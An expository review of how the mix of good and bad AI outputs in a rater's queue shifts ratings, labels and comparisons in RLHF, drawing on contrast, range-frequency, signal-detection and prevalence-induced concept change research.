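# How the Quality of Behavior Shown to Evaluators Shapes the Feedback They Give

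## How the mix of good and bad behavior reaches an evaluator

Developers train many AI systems on judgments of quality. An evaluator, who may be a person or another AI model, scores the system's behavior, labels it or compares it with an alternative, and training then makes the behavior judged better more common. Evaluators usually judge many pieces of behavior in a row, and these may be mostly poor, mostly good or a mixture. Psychologists and examination researchers have known for decades that the surrounding items can change the score an item receives. It is much less clear whether, or how much, this happens when people judge AI systems, because few studies of language models have deliberately varied the quality mix, meaning the proportions of poor, middling and good behavior that an evaluator sees.

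Suppose an agent books a traveler onto the right train but fails to mention that the ticket is nonrefundable. Three raters score the booking out of seven. The first has spent the morning rating agents that chose the wrong day or invented a train, and gives it a 6. The second has seen almost nothing but faultless bookings and gives it a 3. The third has seen some of each and gives it a 4. All three scored the same behavior, so it is unclear which score a developer should train on.

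A mixed queue also affects the score, so even the 4, which looks safest, is not neutral. In range-frequency theory, a standard account of rating scales, an item's score depends on its place among the other items, whatever they are. Averaging the three scores would help if raters with poor queues and raters with good queues were equally common. Often they are not, because raters on one project in one week tend to see output from the same model. If that model is mostly bad at booking trains, every rater has a poor queue, like the rater who gave a 6.

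There may also be no context-free score to recover. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* that annotators often form a preference on the spot from whatever the situation makes salient. They accept that people probably do hold stable preferences where one answer is clearly better than another. A competent booking with one omission is not such a case, so the developer may do better to ask whether the scores compared in training came from similar contexts.

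### The feedback loop

Most of the behavior that evaluators judge comes from the system being trained. The best-known example is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human judgments of its outputs. It starts from a policy, the rule by which an agent or model chooses its actions or answers. A language model's policy is a set of probabilities over possible responses to a prompt. The developer samples some of the behavior the policy produces, and raters judge the sample. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2024) calls the probability distribution behind that sample the "target distribution". This distribution determines the mix of good and bad behavior that raters see, whether the developer samples the agent's behavior at random or uses a more elaborate strategy for choosing questions.

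A reward model then learns to predict the judgments, so that it can score outputs no rater has seen. With comparisons, the usual choice is the Bradley–Terry model. Write r(x, y) for the score of response y to prompt x. The model puts the probability that a rater prefers y to y′ at

P(y preferred to y′) = σ(r(x, y) − r(x, y′)),

where σ is a function that turns any number into one between 0 and 1. Equal scores give a probability of one half, and a wide gap gives near certainty. Fitting the reward model means adjusting r until these probabilities match the choices that raters made. The policy then trains to produce responses with high r, usually under a penalty for straying too far from where it began. Some methods skip the reward model and update the policy directly from the judgments.

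After the update, the policy behaves differently, and *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) explains that its outputs are now unlike those the reward model was trained on. The remedy is to have evaluators judge the new outputs. Data are on-policy if they come from the model being trained or a recent version of it, and off-policy if they come from other models, older versions or people. In *Preference Data*, a chapter of an online book on RLHF, Lambert notes that practitioners use "on-policy" more loosely than reinforcement learning theorists do, to cover anything from the current family of models. Lambert also writes that a vendor usually delivers judgments in weekly batches over perhaps six weeks, and the developer hopes to see the model improve by the fourth or fifth week.

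*CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 rounds of releasing, evaluating and retraining the chat characters that Meta offers on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. After each release, the team sampled conversations, removed near-duplicates, and capped any single character at 3% of the sample. Annotators answered set questions about a response, ranked pairs of responses or rewrote bad ones. The team trained reward models on the rankings and used them to build the next version. Over the project, the share of responses that violated instructions fell from 26.6% to 5.8%, so a rater drawing responses at random would have met a violation in about one response in four at the start and one in seventeen at the end. The team's main test of success, how much users engaged with each version, doesn't show whether such a rater would also have become stricter about what counts as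 a violation.

If raters' standards do rise as the model improves, their ratings can hide the improvement. For example, if an agent's work improves by one point on the seven-point scale while raters, used to better work, begin to rate the same work one point lower, the average rating stays flat and the developer sees a plateau. Worse, a reward model trained on the pooled ratings learns to treat the old and new behavior as equally good.

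### Contrast, assimilation, anchoring and adaptation

Contrast occurs when the context pushes an evaluator's judgment away from it. *Relatively speaking* (2015) reports this effect among 61 clinicians who watched the same videos of first-year doctors in different orders. A borderline performance averaged 2.96 when it followed a good one and 3.55 when nothing came before it. A good performance scored 5.01 instead of 4.36 when it followed a poor one. The tone of the clinicians' written comments also shifted, which suggests that the order affected their impressions as well as the way they turned those impressions into numbers.

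Assimilation occurs when a judgment is pulled toward its context. In *Sequential Effects in Essay Ratings*, Zhao, Andersson and colleagues (2017) analyzed 146,727 scores that 88 raters gave to English essays in a Chinese entrance examination. Essays scored 1.79 points higher, out of 20, when all nine preceding essays had received high marks than when none had. Such long runs of high marks were rare. A much more common difference, four high marks among the nine instead of one, was associated with an increase of about 0.6 points. Because the analysis measured the earlier essays only by the raters' own marks, a rater who became more lenient for an hour could produce a similar pattern.

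These two effects predict opposite errors. For the train booking they would look like this:

| What the rater has mostly seen | Score under contrast | Score under assimilation |
|---|---|---|
| Poor bookings | 6 | 3 |
| Good bookings | 3 | 6 |
| A mixture | 4 | 4 |

To correct a rating for context, a developer has to know the direction of the effect. Suppose a rater who has been reading poor work gives the next item a 3. A developer who expects contrast might subtract a point and a half, but if the effect was assimilation, the 3 was already too low and the correction would lower it to 1.5. It isn't obvious which effect applies to paid annotators. Earlier experiments on essays, mostly with inexperienced raters and few essays each, had found contrast. Zhao and colleagues suggest that assimilation is more likely when the items are similar, the judges are confident and the work is tiring. Much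 annotation fits that description, but that is a reason to expect assimilation rather than a measurement of it.

One cause of assimilation is anchoring, in which a person starts from an earlier value and adjusts too little from it. *Perceptual anchoring effects* recounts Tversky and Kahneman's classic demonstration. Participants saw a roulette wheel produce a number, said whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was above or below it, and then estimated the percentage. Those who had seen a low number gave lower estimates, although the wheel had nothing to do with the question. In rating work, the earlier value could be the score the rater has just given.

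Adaptation is slower, a gradual change in an evaluator's standard as exposure accumulates. *The sights and insights of examiners in objective structured clinical examinations*, a review, reports that clinical examiners tend to blend the performances they have watched, especially the early ones, into a standard for judging the next, with little insight into doing so. Adaptation of this kind can produce contrast, since seeing mostly good work raises the standard. But a standard can also shift without any sign of contrast. In *Determining influence, interaction and causality of contrast and sequence effects*, Yeates, Moult and colleagues (2022) placed recorded performances among the live candidates in a real examination, early in the session for some examiners and late for others. On a scale from 6 to 27, the recordings averaged 19.9 early and 18.6 late. Whether stronger or weaker candidates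 had come just before made no difference. Because the recordings were the same, the drop came from the examiners, though fatigue could explain it as easily as accumulated exposure.

### Ratings, labels and comparisons

Context may not affect every kind of feedback equally. In an absolute rating, the rater scores one item on a scale, such as one to seven, and decides what the numbers mean. A shift in the rater's standard can therefore directly change scores anywhere on the scale.

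To give a yes/no label, a rater decides whether an item is a case of something. Nie and colleagues, for instance, always asked their annotators whether a response was a false refusal. The rater needs a decision criterion, which is the level of evidence at which to say yes. If context moves the criterion, only the items close to it change label, but the effect on those items can be large. Yeates and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which the quality of preceding performances shifted pass/fail decisions on borderline candidates by 31 percentage points. The thumbs-up button in a chat application also collects a two-way label, but users choose which answers to label.

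A comparison of two outputs asks which is better, sometimes with a degree of preference attached. It has an obvious attraction. If a morning of poor work adds the same amount c to the rater's opinion of both answers, then

(r(x, y) + c) − (r(x, y′) + c) = r(x, y) − r(x, y′),

and the shift drops out of the Bradley–Terry formula altogether. It does not drop out if context changes what the rater cares about, for instance by making a missing refund warning seem trivial beside an invented train. A comparison also conveys less than a rating. As Lambert points out, the chosen answer is only better than the alternative shown, and both may be wrong.

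The three formats can order the same two answers differently. Ghafouri and colleagues cite a long-established finding, the preference reversal, in which people choose A over B yet give B the higher rating. The line between absolute and relative feedback is also partly a convention. Metz and colleagues observe that when a rater sees items one after another, all feedback could count as relative to what came before. They reserve the word "relative" for feedback on items that the rater explicitly contrasts in an immediate shared context.

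### What evaluators judge and how they judge it

Changing the mix of good and bad behavior changes which behavior evaluators judge, so the reward model learns from different examples. It may also change how evaluators judge any given piece of behavior, and only this change in judgment is a context effect. The change in examples is the main confound, because it can make training better or worse even if evaluators would judge each piece of behavior the same way as before.

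The usual argument for on-policy data concerns only which examples raters see, and doesn't depend on raters judging them any differently. Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) proposed collecting judgments on the outputs of its latest models in the hope of getting more data at the top of the quality range, where a reward model must learn finer distinctions.

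*Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the examples can matter even when the evaluator's standard stays fixed. The paper compares several ways of collecting choices between responses for training a language model with nine billion parameters. In offline RLHF, the starting policy supplies every response. In periodic RLHF, a newly trained policy takes over after every 400 batches of 64 prompts. In online RLHF, the policy changes after each batch. A further version also picks the pair of responses about which its reward model is most uncertain, and with fewer than 20,000 choices it matched offline RLHF with 200,000. In every version, a larger model simulated the evaluator, scoring each response with a fixed rule and carrying no memory from one pair to the next. The tenfold reduction in choices therefore came from better-chosen examples and changes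 to the learning algorithm, not from a shifting standard. Human raters in the online version would have seen the responses steadily improve, and the simulation leaves out any effect this would have had on them.

With real raters, the quality of the answers and the raters' standards can change at the same time. Meta collected more than a million comparisons for *Llama 2* (2023) in 14 weekly batches, using better models as it went, and the share of pairs that raters called "negligibly better or unsure" rose dramatically. Meta attributes this to the difficulty of telling two high-quality answers apart. That is surely part of the reason, but some of the rise could also have come from a change in what raters considered a significant difference, and Meta was adding new annotators and longer conversations over the same period. For *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024), Meta went through six rounds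 and made the prompts more complex as the model improved, so the tasks got harder as the answers got better.

To separate the two, a study has to reverse the simulator design by holding the behavior fixed and varying what surrounds it, as the medical researchers did with their videos and others have done with people training a virtual dog. *RLHF-Blender* (Metz, Lindner and colleagues, 2023) presents an interface that could be used to run such a test on learning agents. The interface can show raters episodes from agents of different skill levels, and the paper lists the stage of training among the factors that may affect feedback quality.

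Existing preference data are a poor substitute. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) points out that the datasets open to analysis usually don't record what a rater had seen before a given judgment. The paper's untested hypothesis is about raters under stress, but the same reasoning applies to what raters have seen. A reward model learns an average preference over the conditions in which raters made their choices. If those conditions shift judgments in different directions around a stable standard, the effect will average out with more data. If they mostly shift judgments in one direction, as they might when all raters read the same model's output, more data will only make the developer more confident in the shifted result.

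## Theories of how context sets a rating

Psychologists have tested several theories of how context shifts a rating, using gray squares, salty water, small payments and exam marks. In all of these theories, people judge an item relative to other items, but the theories differ on whether the rating depends on the average of the items, the extremes, or the item's rank among the others. To compare their predictions, suppose that every piece of behavior has a true quality between 0 and 100, although real behavior may have no such number.

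### Distance from an average

Harry Helson's adaptation-level theory is the simplest. A person judges an item by its distance from a neutral point, the adaptation level, which is roughly a running average of what the person has met before. Helson built on earlier work on brightness. According to *methods of adaptation level* (2014), a page of online study notes, the formula that fitted judgments of samples seen on a background was

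AL = K(A₀³ × Ā)^(1/4),

where A₀ is the brightness of the background, Ā is the logarithmic mean of the samples' brightnesses and K is a constant. The background therefore counts three times as heavily as the samples. In its general form the theory pools the items a person is judging, their surroundings and the residue of earlier experience.

For ratings of quality, a plain average is enough to show the idea. Write s for an item's quality, m for the middle of the rating scale and b for the number of scale points that one point of quality is worth. Then

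score = m + b(s − AL).

Suppose the level moves one-tenth of the way toward each new item. If a rater who is used to quality 34 then sees ten items of quality 80, the level rises to about 64. An item of quality 50 was 16 points above the level before the good items arrived and is 14 points below it afterward, even if the rater never decided to become stricter.

So a mostly poor queue raises every score, a mostly good queue lowers every score, and an even mixture keeps the neutral point near the middle of the quality range. Apart from how recent the items are, only their average quality matters. A queue of all 50s should have the same effect as one split evenly between 10s and 90s.

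Once an evaluator's neutral point has shifted to match the average quality of the items in the queue, the average score is the middle of the scale whether the model is bad or good.

### Range and rank

Allen Parducci's range-frequency theory grew out of experiments that contradicted Helson's. Parducci supposed that raters follow two habits at once. One is to divide the distance between the worst and best items into equal stretches, one for each point on the scale. The other is to use each point on the scale about equally often. These habits conflict when the items bunch together, and the rating is a compromise. In *Contextual Skewing and Overall Mean Judgment*, Parducci writes the compromise as

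J = wR + (1 − w)F.

R is the item's place in the range, so an item halfway between the worst and the best has an R of 0.5. F is its rank, the share of the other items that fall below it. The weight w lies between 0 and 1, and experiments have usually put it near 0.5. J also runs from 0 to 1, so on a five-point scale the rating is 1 + 4J.

Here is what happens to an item of quality 50 in four different sets, with w = 0.5:

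| Items the rater sees | Average quality | R of the 50 | F of the 50 | Rating of the 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly poor: 10, 15, 20, 25, 30, 50, 90 | 34.3 | 0.5 | 5/6 | 3.67 |
| Even: 10, 20, 35, 50, 65, 80, 90 | 50 | 0.5 | 1/2 | 3.00 |
| Mostly good: 10, 50, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 65.7 | 0.5 | 1/6 | 2.33 |
| Mostly good, without the 10: 50, 70, 75, 80, 85, 90 | 75 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 |

In the mostly poor set, the item ranks above five of the other six. J is therefore 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 5/6, or about 0.67, which becomes 3.67 on the five-point scale. In the mostly good set, the item ranks above only one of the other six, and its rating falls to 2.33. Both sets have the same range, so the difference in ratings comes entirely from rank.

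The most surprising result is in the last row, where removing one terrible item makes the item of quality 50 the worst the rater has seen, and its rating drops from 2.33 to 1. The average rating of the whole set also drops, from 3.39 to 3.25, even though the average quality rises from 65.7 to 75. A developer who fixes a model's worst failure could therefore see the model's ratings fall.

Real raters would probably not react so sharply. They remember bad answers from other days and can imagine worse ones. In a simulated gambling experiment by Marsh and Parducci, players could win up to $200 but lose at most $100, and they called the largest loss only moderately dissatisfying. The players seem to have judged it against a $200 loss that never occurred. If raters do the same with answers, the 10 may still affect their scores after it has left the queue.

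### What carries over from one context to another

R and F both rise with quality, so within a single set a better item always scores higher than a worse one, whatever else the set contains. Range-frequency effects therefore matter little to a developer who only wants to rank the answers in one batch.

Ratings from different sets can rank items in the wrong order. In the mostly good set, an item of quality 75 has an R of 0.81 and an F of 0.5, which gives it a rating of 3.63. The item of quality 50 in the mostly poor set got 3.67, so pooling the two sets would rank it slightly above the item of quality 75.

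Context also changes the distances between scores. The gap between the 50 and the 90 is 1.33 points in the mostly poor set and 2.67 points in the mostly good one, because raters spread their scores further apart where the items are crowded. A developer who wants fine distinctions among good answers therefore has a reason to show raters mostly good ones, provided the scores never have to be comparable with scores from elsewhere.

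### Experiments on range and skew

Adaptation-level theory and range-frequency theory predict the same direction for every change in the table, so an ordinary contrast effect supports both. Distinguishing them requires changing one feature of the context while holding another fixed.

One way to distinguish adaptation-level theory from range-frequency theory is to keep the average quality the same and change the range. An item of quality 60 might appear with items of quality 40, 45, 50 and 55, or with items of quality 10, 40, 65 and 75. Both sets average 50 when the 60 is included, so adaptation-level theory predicts the same rating for the item in each. Range-frequency theory predicts a 5 in the first set, where the item is the best, and about 3.5 in the second.

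Parducci ran a test of this kind with money in the 1960s. Participants turned over cards to win small sums and rated their satisfaction with each sum from 1 to 7. One group's payoffs ranged from 1 to 21 cents, with most near the top of the range, while the other's ranged from 7 to 27 cents, with most near the bottom. Both groups' payoffs averaged 14 cents. The first group's ratings averaged 4.5. The second group's averaged 3.4, and none of its 30 members had an average as high as 4.5.

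Range-frequency theory predicts the two averages quite closely. From the formula for J, Parducci derives

average J = 0.5 + w(mean − midpoint)/range,

where the midpoint is halfway between the lowest and highest items. With w = 0.5 this comes to about 4.5 for the first group and 3.5 for the second. Adaptation-level theory predicts no difference, because both groups were adapting to 14 cents. Adding their earlier experience of money doesn't rescue it, since there is no reason to think that one group had more of it.

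The same formula implies that a few superb items can lower the average rating. If half of the 21-cent payoffs became 30-cent payoffs, the first group would win more money, but its predicted average rating would fall from 4.5 to 4.0. Parducci doesn't report a test of this prediction. Similarly, adding some expert-written answers to a queue of decent model answers should make the decent answers look worse to annotators.

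The other way to separate the theories is to keep the range of items fixed and change the skew, which is how much the items bunch at one end. Both theories predict that a middling item will score higher among mostly poor items than among mostly good ones. But the simple form of adaptation-level theory predicts that the change in context shifts every score by the same amount, while range-frequency theory predicts that the worst and best items keep their scores and only those in between shift.

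In *Contextual Effects in Social Judgment* (1983), Mellers and Birnbaum ran this kind of test on a task close to rating quality. They had 160 undergraduates rate the performance of imaginary students on a nine-point scale, and most of the undergraduates based their ratings on two exam scores per student. Every two-exam class included the same 40 imaginary students, plus another 120 who made the class either mostly low-scoring or mostly high-scoring. The 40 shared students got higher ratings in the low-scoring class.

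The shape of the shift also fitted range-frequency theory. Mellers and Birnbaum rescaled the ratings so that the lowest and highest students common to both classes got the same ratings in each, which removes any uniform shift or stretch. The ratings of all 38 shared students in between lay above the straight line joining the extremes when the class was mostly low-scoring, and below it when the class was mostly high-scoring. A theory in which context only shifts or stretches the scale cannot produce that pattern. Showing some of the judges a chart of the class's scores made almost no difference.

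The effects are sizable. Parducci lists ten comparisons between sets bunched near the top and sets bunched near the bottom, with materials that include squares, numbers, sweet drinks and photographs of faces. An item near the middle always received a lower rating in the set bunched near the top, by 11% to 42% of the scale's length, or about 0.4 to 1.7 points on a five-point scale. The worked example, at 33%, is within this range. Even so, the average rating of the whole set was always higher when the items bunched near the top, so raters had not adapted completely.

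Context can shift ratings even on a fine-grained scale. Parducci found smaller effects when people had more categories to choose from, but *Loci of Contextual Effects in Judgment* (Mellers and Birnbaum, 1982) still found a large one on a 100-point scale. Undergraduates rated the darkness of eleven dot patterns. Six patterns, with 12 to 90 dots, were the same for everyone, and the other five were either all fairly light or all fairly dark. On both a five-point and a 100-point scale, students rated the shared patterns in the middle of the range as darker when the other five were light. All eleven patterns were on one sheet of paper, so letting raters see a whole batch before they score any of it may not help.

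### Whether the impression changes or only the number

A lower rating can mean that the rater now thinks less of the item, or that their opinion is the same but they have begun to use the rating scale differently. In the second case, asking raters to compare items instead of rating them should avoid the problem.

In the exam study, context seems to have changed only how judges used the rating numbers. Mellers and Birnbaum assumed that a judge forms an impression of each exam score, adds the two impressions together and turns the sum into a rating. They then worked backward from the ratings to the impressions, separately for each kind of class, and the impressions came out nearly identical. But the judges saw printed scores, which leave less room for a changed impression than an answer to a question about tax law does.

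The results for dot patterns are more mixed. When people judged the difference in darkness between two patterns, their underlying impressions did not depend on which other patterns were on the sheet, but they did when people compared a pattern's darkness with a circle's size. Mellers and Birnbaum conclude that context can change the impression itself when people compare different kinds of things. A rater who weighs one answer's accuracy against another's friendliness may be doing something similar, though these experiments did not test such complex judgments.

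Context can sometimes change people's impressions too, as the clinicians' written comments on the first-year doctors suggested. In an experiment with colors, *The effect of stimulus frequency and range on category differentiation* found that people's judgments of how similar two colors were also depended on the mix of colors they saw, even though they had no categories to apply. The abstract also reports that shifts in labeling fit either range-frequency theory or a model in which people move their decision criterion.

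Sensory fatigue is a less likely explanation. Riskey (1982) had people taste salt solutions and found that a solution seemed saltier when most of the others were weak. Changing the pace and method of tasting altered how salty the solutions seemed but not the size of this context effect. This is evidence against explaining the older taste experiments by sensory fatigue, which was never very plausible for people reading text.

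### Samples from memory

Range-frequency theory describes the rating but does not explain how a person would work out a range and a rank. In 2006, Stewart and colleagues proposed a mechanism for the rank, called decision by sampling. A person recalls a few comparable items, some recent and some from long ago, and counts how many the new item beats.

If a rater of the mostly poor set recalls three of the other six items at random, half the time those three will include the 90, and the 50 will beat only two of them. The other half of the time, it will beat all three. If the rater converts the share of recalled items that the 50 beats into a score, the 50 gets either 3.67 or 5, for an average of 4.33. In the mostly good set, the same procedure gives it either 1 or 2.33, for an average of 1.67. The mix of items therefore shifts the average score, and random recall makes the same rater's scores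 inconsistent.

However, rank alone cannot explain the payoff experiment. If people had compared each payoff only with the others in the session, both groups would have averaged 4, the middle of the scale. They averaged 4.5 and 3.4, so the range must have mattered too. Decision by sampling is more useful for explaining where a rater's context comes from. A rater with years of relevant experience can recall more than the items they saw that morning, so their ratings should be harder to shift.

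It is less clear how long a shift lasts. In *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change*, Albrecht and Spektor note that decision by sampling includes a way for people to update what they have stored in memory, but doesn't specify whether the change is lasting or a temporary effect of recent items. This matters to a developer who moves raters from a poor model to a good one, because the raters' old standards might take an afternoon or a month to fade.

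Memory also has its own distortions. *How many calories were in those hamburgers again?* found that the values people recalled fit a model in which comparing an item with its close neighbors distorts the memory of it, rather than range-frequency theory. The context a rater remembers from one week to the next may therefore differ from the one in the annotation log.

An item can even supply its own context. In a well-known experiment by Birnbaum, people who rated the size of the number 9 gave it a higher score than other people gave 221. *Illusory inconsistencies in judgment* (Leong, McKenzie and colleagues, 2019) showed that this result came from the response scale. About half the people rating 9 on a scale from 1 to 10 answered "9", and the order reversed when people used a slider without numbers.

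Two new results from the slider supported Birnbaum's broader point. The number's average rating was 2.43 when written as 9 and 1.94 when written as 009, presumably because the zeros suggest a comparison with three-digit numbers. Separate groups also rated −2 as larger than 2. Leong and colleagues conclude that these results uphold the warning against comparing ratings from people who each saw a different item. Similarly, an answer formatted like a legal opinion might be compared with legal opinions and score lower than the same advice in a casual message, even if both raters had identical queues.

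### Attention to similarity or difference

All of these theories predict contrast, so none explains why an essay scores higher after a run of highly marked essays, as Zhao and colleagues found in the Chinese examination.

The psychologists Thomas Mussweiler and Fritz Strack helped develop an account of why judgments can move either toward or away from a standard. When people compare an item with a standard, they first form a quick sense of whether the two are broadly alike. If so, they look for further similarities, which pull the judgment toward the standard; if not, they look for differences, which push it away. In the roulette-wheel demonstration, people who wonder whether 65% of African countries belong to the United Nations think of reasons why the figure might be about that high, and they still have those reasons in mind when they make their estimate.

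Whether the train booking with the missing refund warning gets a higher or lower score would depend on what was wrong with the booking before it. If the earlier booking left out the seat number, the rater may be looking for omissions and mark the missing warning harshly. If it invented a train, the rater is more likely to notice that this train exists and give a higher score. A developer who knows only the proportion of poor items in the queue would be unable to predict whether a poor booking will raise or lower the next score.

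Schwarz and Bless proposed a related account, in which the effect of context depends on whether people include it in their idea of what they are judging. After thinking about politicians involved in scandals, people rated politicians in general as less trustworthy, because that group includes the scandalous ones. They rated other individual politicians as more trustworthy, because they compared each one with the scandalous politicians. A rater who treats successive answers as samples of one model's work could follow the first pattern, and a rater who treats them as competing entries could follow the second.

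Ratings can also depend on whether items appear together or one after another. Wedell and colleagues found that an unattractive face received higher ratings beside an attractive one, but lower ratings after one. Range-frequency theory has no obvious way to explain this reversal, since the faces were the same.

The similarity account can explain almost any result after the fact, which is its weakness. A researcher can say that the items seemed alike if scores move toward the context, and that they seemed different if scores move away. To test the account, the researcher has to fix the similarity in advance, for example by making two queues whose earlier items are equal in quality but have either the same kind of fault as the item being rated or a different kind. Range-frequency theory predicts no difference in that item's ratings between the two queues.

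Both accounts could also be right about the same rater. The whole set could push a score away while the most recent item pulls it back. Shuffling a fixed set of items would help separate these influences, because it changes each item's neighbors but not the range or ranks in the full set. Having raters watch some items without scoring them would separate two explanations of the pull. The pull should disappear after an unscored item if it comes from anchoring on the last score, but remain if it comes from looking for similarities.

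## Laboratory experiments in which one kind of case becomes rare

Evaluators of AI systems often give yes/no labels instead of scores, for example when judging whether an answer is unsafe. If training works, unsafe answers become rare and the evaluator answers "no" more and more often. In some laboratory versions of this situation, people start answering "yes" to cases they used to let pass, while in others they miss cases they would once have caught. Which of these happens seems to depend a lot on whether anyone tells them when they are wrong.

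### Sensitivity and the decision criterion

Signal detection theory describes a rater with two numbers. Sensitivity, or d′ ("d-prime"), measures how well the rater can tell bad answers from acceptable ones. The decision criterion, c, is higher for a rater who wants more evidence before calling an answer bad. Both come from the hit rate H, which is the share of bad answers the rater flags, and the false-alarm rate F, which is the share of acceptable answers the rater flags by mistake:

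d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −(z(H) + z(F))/2

Here z turns a percentage into a distance from the middle of a bell curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. The three raters below are equally good at telling answers apart, with a d′ of 2, but they would give a developer very different labels:

| Rater | c | Bad answers flagged | Acceptable answers flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
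| Quick to flag | −0.5 | 93% | 31% |
| Neutral | 0 | 84% | 16% |
| Slow to flag | 0.5 | 69% | 7% |

Suppose the neutral rater labels 1,000 answers. If half of them are bad, the rater misses 79 bad answers and wrongly flags 79 acceptable ones. If only 100 are bad, the same rater misses 16 and wrongly flags 143, so nine in ten of the mistakes are false alarms.

A rater who wants to make as few mistakes as possible should therefore flag less readily. If a share p of the answers is bad, the best criterion is ln((1 − p)/p)/d′, which is about 1.1 when p is 10%. This cuts mistakes from 159 to 70, but the rater now misses 54 of the 100 bad answers. That is a poor strategy only if a miss is worse than a false alarm, as it usually is with unsafe behavior.

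### Blue dots, threatening faces and research proposals

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018), in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*, showed 21 students 1,000 dots, one at a time, ranging from very purple to very blue, and asked whether each was blue. For one group, half the dots always came from the blue half of the range. For the other, the share of blue dots was 50% for the first 200 trials, then fell in steps to 6% by trial 351 and stayed there. The students were not told whether their answers were right. The first group labeled each color the same way at the end as at the start, while the second group began to call purple dots blue.

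The shift can be large. Devine, Neumann and colleagues (2020), in *Prevalence-Induced Concept Change in Older Adults*, repeated the experiment with 800 dots. When a dot was one-third of the way from purple to blue, 19% of the young adults for whom blue dots became rare called it blue in the first 200 trials, and 73% did in the last 200.

Levari and colleagues tried several ways of preventing the shift. It still occurred when they told people that blue dots would become less common, and when they asked people to give the same answer whenever a color came up again. Adding a $10 prize for the five most consistent people reduced the shift but didn't remove it. The coefficient measuring the shift was 15.3 for this group, compared with 22.0 for people with no special instructions and 27.8 for people who were only asked to be consistent. A sudden drop in the share of blue dots from 50% to 6% had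 about the same effect as a gradual one. When blue dots instead went from rare to common, people became less willing to call a dot blue, so the shift wasn't simply a result of doing the task for a long time.

Two further experiments used judgments closer to those that evaluators of AI make. In the first, as threatening faces became rarer over 800 trials, students began to see a threat in faces they had earlier called harmless. In the second, 84 other students acted as an ethics board and approved or rejected 240 short research proposals, which other people had already rated for how ethical they were. One ambiguous proposal was to give people a plant that causes itching and tell them it was a remedy for itching. As the share of clearly unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%, the students rejected more of the ambiguous ones. In the replication by Devine and colleagues, young adults'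 rejection rate for one fairly unethical proposal rose from 33% to 50%.

Levari and colleagues didn't calculate d′, because "Is this dot blue?" has no objectively correct answer. Many questions about AI behavior don't have one either. The experiments therefore show that people's labels changed, but not whether the purple dots looked bluer to them. Range-frequency theory predicts the change in labels, since a purplish dot ranks higher for blueness when most of the others are purple. A later experiment by Levari also gives the theory some support. Albrecht and Spektor report that the shift in that experiment shrank or disappeared when the blue dots also covered a wider range of colors as they became rarer.

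### Rare targets in visual search

People searching for a target, by contrast, miss it more often when it is rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, and 30% when only 1% did. Psychologists call this the low-prevalence effect, and they have found it with baggage scans, mammograms and driving hazards. In the laboratory, miss rates can exceed 40% when prevalence is 10% or below, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* (2017).

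Searchers miss more targets when targets are rare, partly because their criterion changes and partly because they give up sooner. A rater reading a long agent log for a rare violation could also stop before reaching it. A clearer definition of a violation would not prevent this, because the mistake doesn't depend on where the rater draws the line between bad and acceptable behavior. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, found that adding trials with known targets and feedback reduced misses without changing the criterion, though mainly for the kinds of target that appeared in those trials.

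*Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026) reports that, as positive cases became rarer, labelers missed a larger share of them and raised fewer false alarms. In one experiment, the average labeler missed 51.1% of the positive cases in blocks where they made up 10% of the items. Combining judgments from more labelers reduced errors in almost every condition, but it did not reduce the misses in these blocks.

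A majority vote is more accurate than the individual raters only if each is right more than half the time. If five independent raters each miss 30% of bad answers, the majority vote misses about 16%, but if each misses 51.1%, it misses about 52%.

### Whether people learn of their mistakes

People in the dot experiments never learned whether they were right, whereas searchers in most low-prevalence experiments did. Lyu, Levari and colleagues (2021), in *Feedback moderates the effect of prevalence on perceptual decisions*, tested whether this difference explained the opposite results. Each person judged 600 dots with feedback after every answer and another 600 without it. About half the group started with feedback. In each set, the share of blue dots dropped without warning from 50% to 10% after the first 200 trials.

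The results from 51 people supported the explanation. Once blue dots were rare, people called fewer dots blue with feedback and more dots blue without it. Lyu and colleagues took the middle of the color range as the boundary between blue and not blue, and found that d′, which measures how well people tell the two apart, barely changed. People's criterion for calling a dot blue had shifted.

Lyu and colleagues suggest that people react to what they can observe about their own performance. Without feedback, they may notice that they are saying "not blue" more often, suspect that they have become too reluctant to say "blue", and overcorrect. With feedback, they can see that most of their mistakes are false alarms (as they were for the neutral rater with 100 bad answers), so they say "blue" less often.

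A second experiment, in which 48 people judged whether shapes were rounded or bumpy, gave similar results except when feedback came first. People who had just judged rare targets with feedback stayed reluctant to say yes after the feedback stopped, even though half the shapes were targets again. They did not become more willing to say yes when targets later became rare. In the dot experiment, people who started with feedback also stayed more reluctant afterward, but they still became more willing to say "blue" when blue dots became rare.

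The shift in criterion is only part of the effect. In both experiments, when people received feedback and targets were rare, they missed even some of the clearest targets and answered faster. For some groups in the shape experiment, d′ also fell by about 0.25.

In *Effects of prevalence and feedback in the identification of blast cells*, Lyu, Trueblood and Wolfe (2025) tested whether expertise makes a difference. They asked 25 novices and 21 medical professionals to pick out blast cells, which are often a sign of leukemia, from photographs of white blood cells. When the share of blast cells fell from 50% to 20%, both groups became less willing to call a cell a blast if they had feedback, although the shift was smaller among the professionals. Without feedback, neither group's willingness changed significantly.

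The cell experiment also shows that a learned criterion can last after blast cells stop being rare. Novices who started with feedback first did a run with few blast cells, then one without feedback in which half the cells were blast cells. Their criterion averaged 0.89 in the second run, well above that of the slow-to-flag rater in the table, and showed no sign of returning to neutral over 120 cells. Novices who started without feedback had a criterion of 0.04 at the same prevalence.

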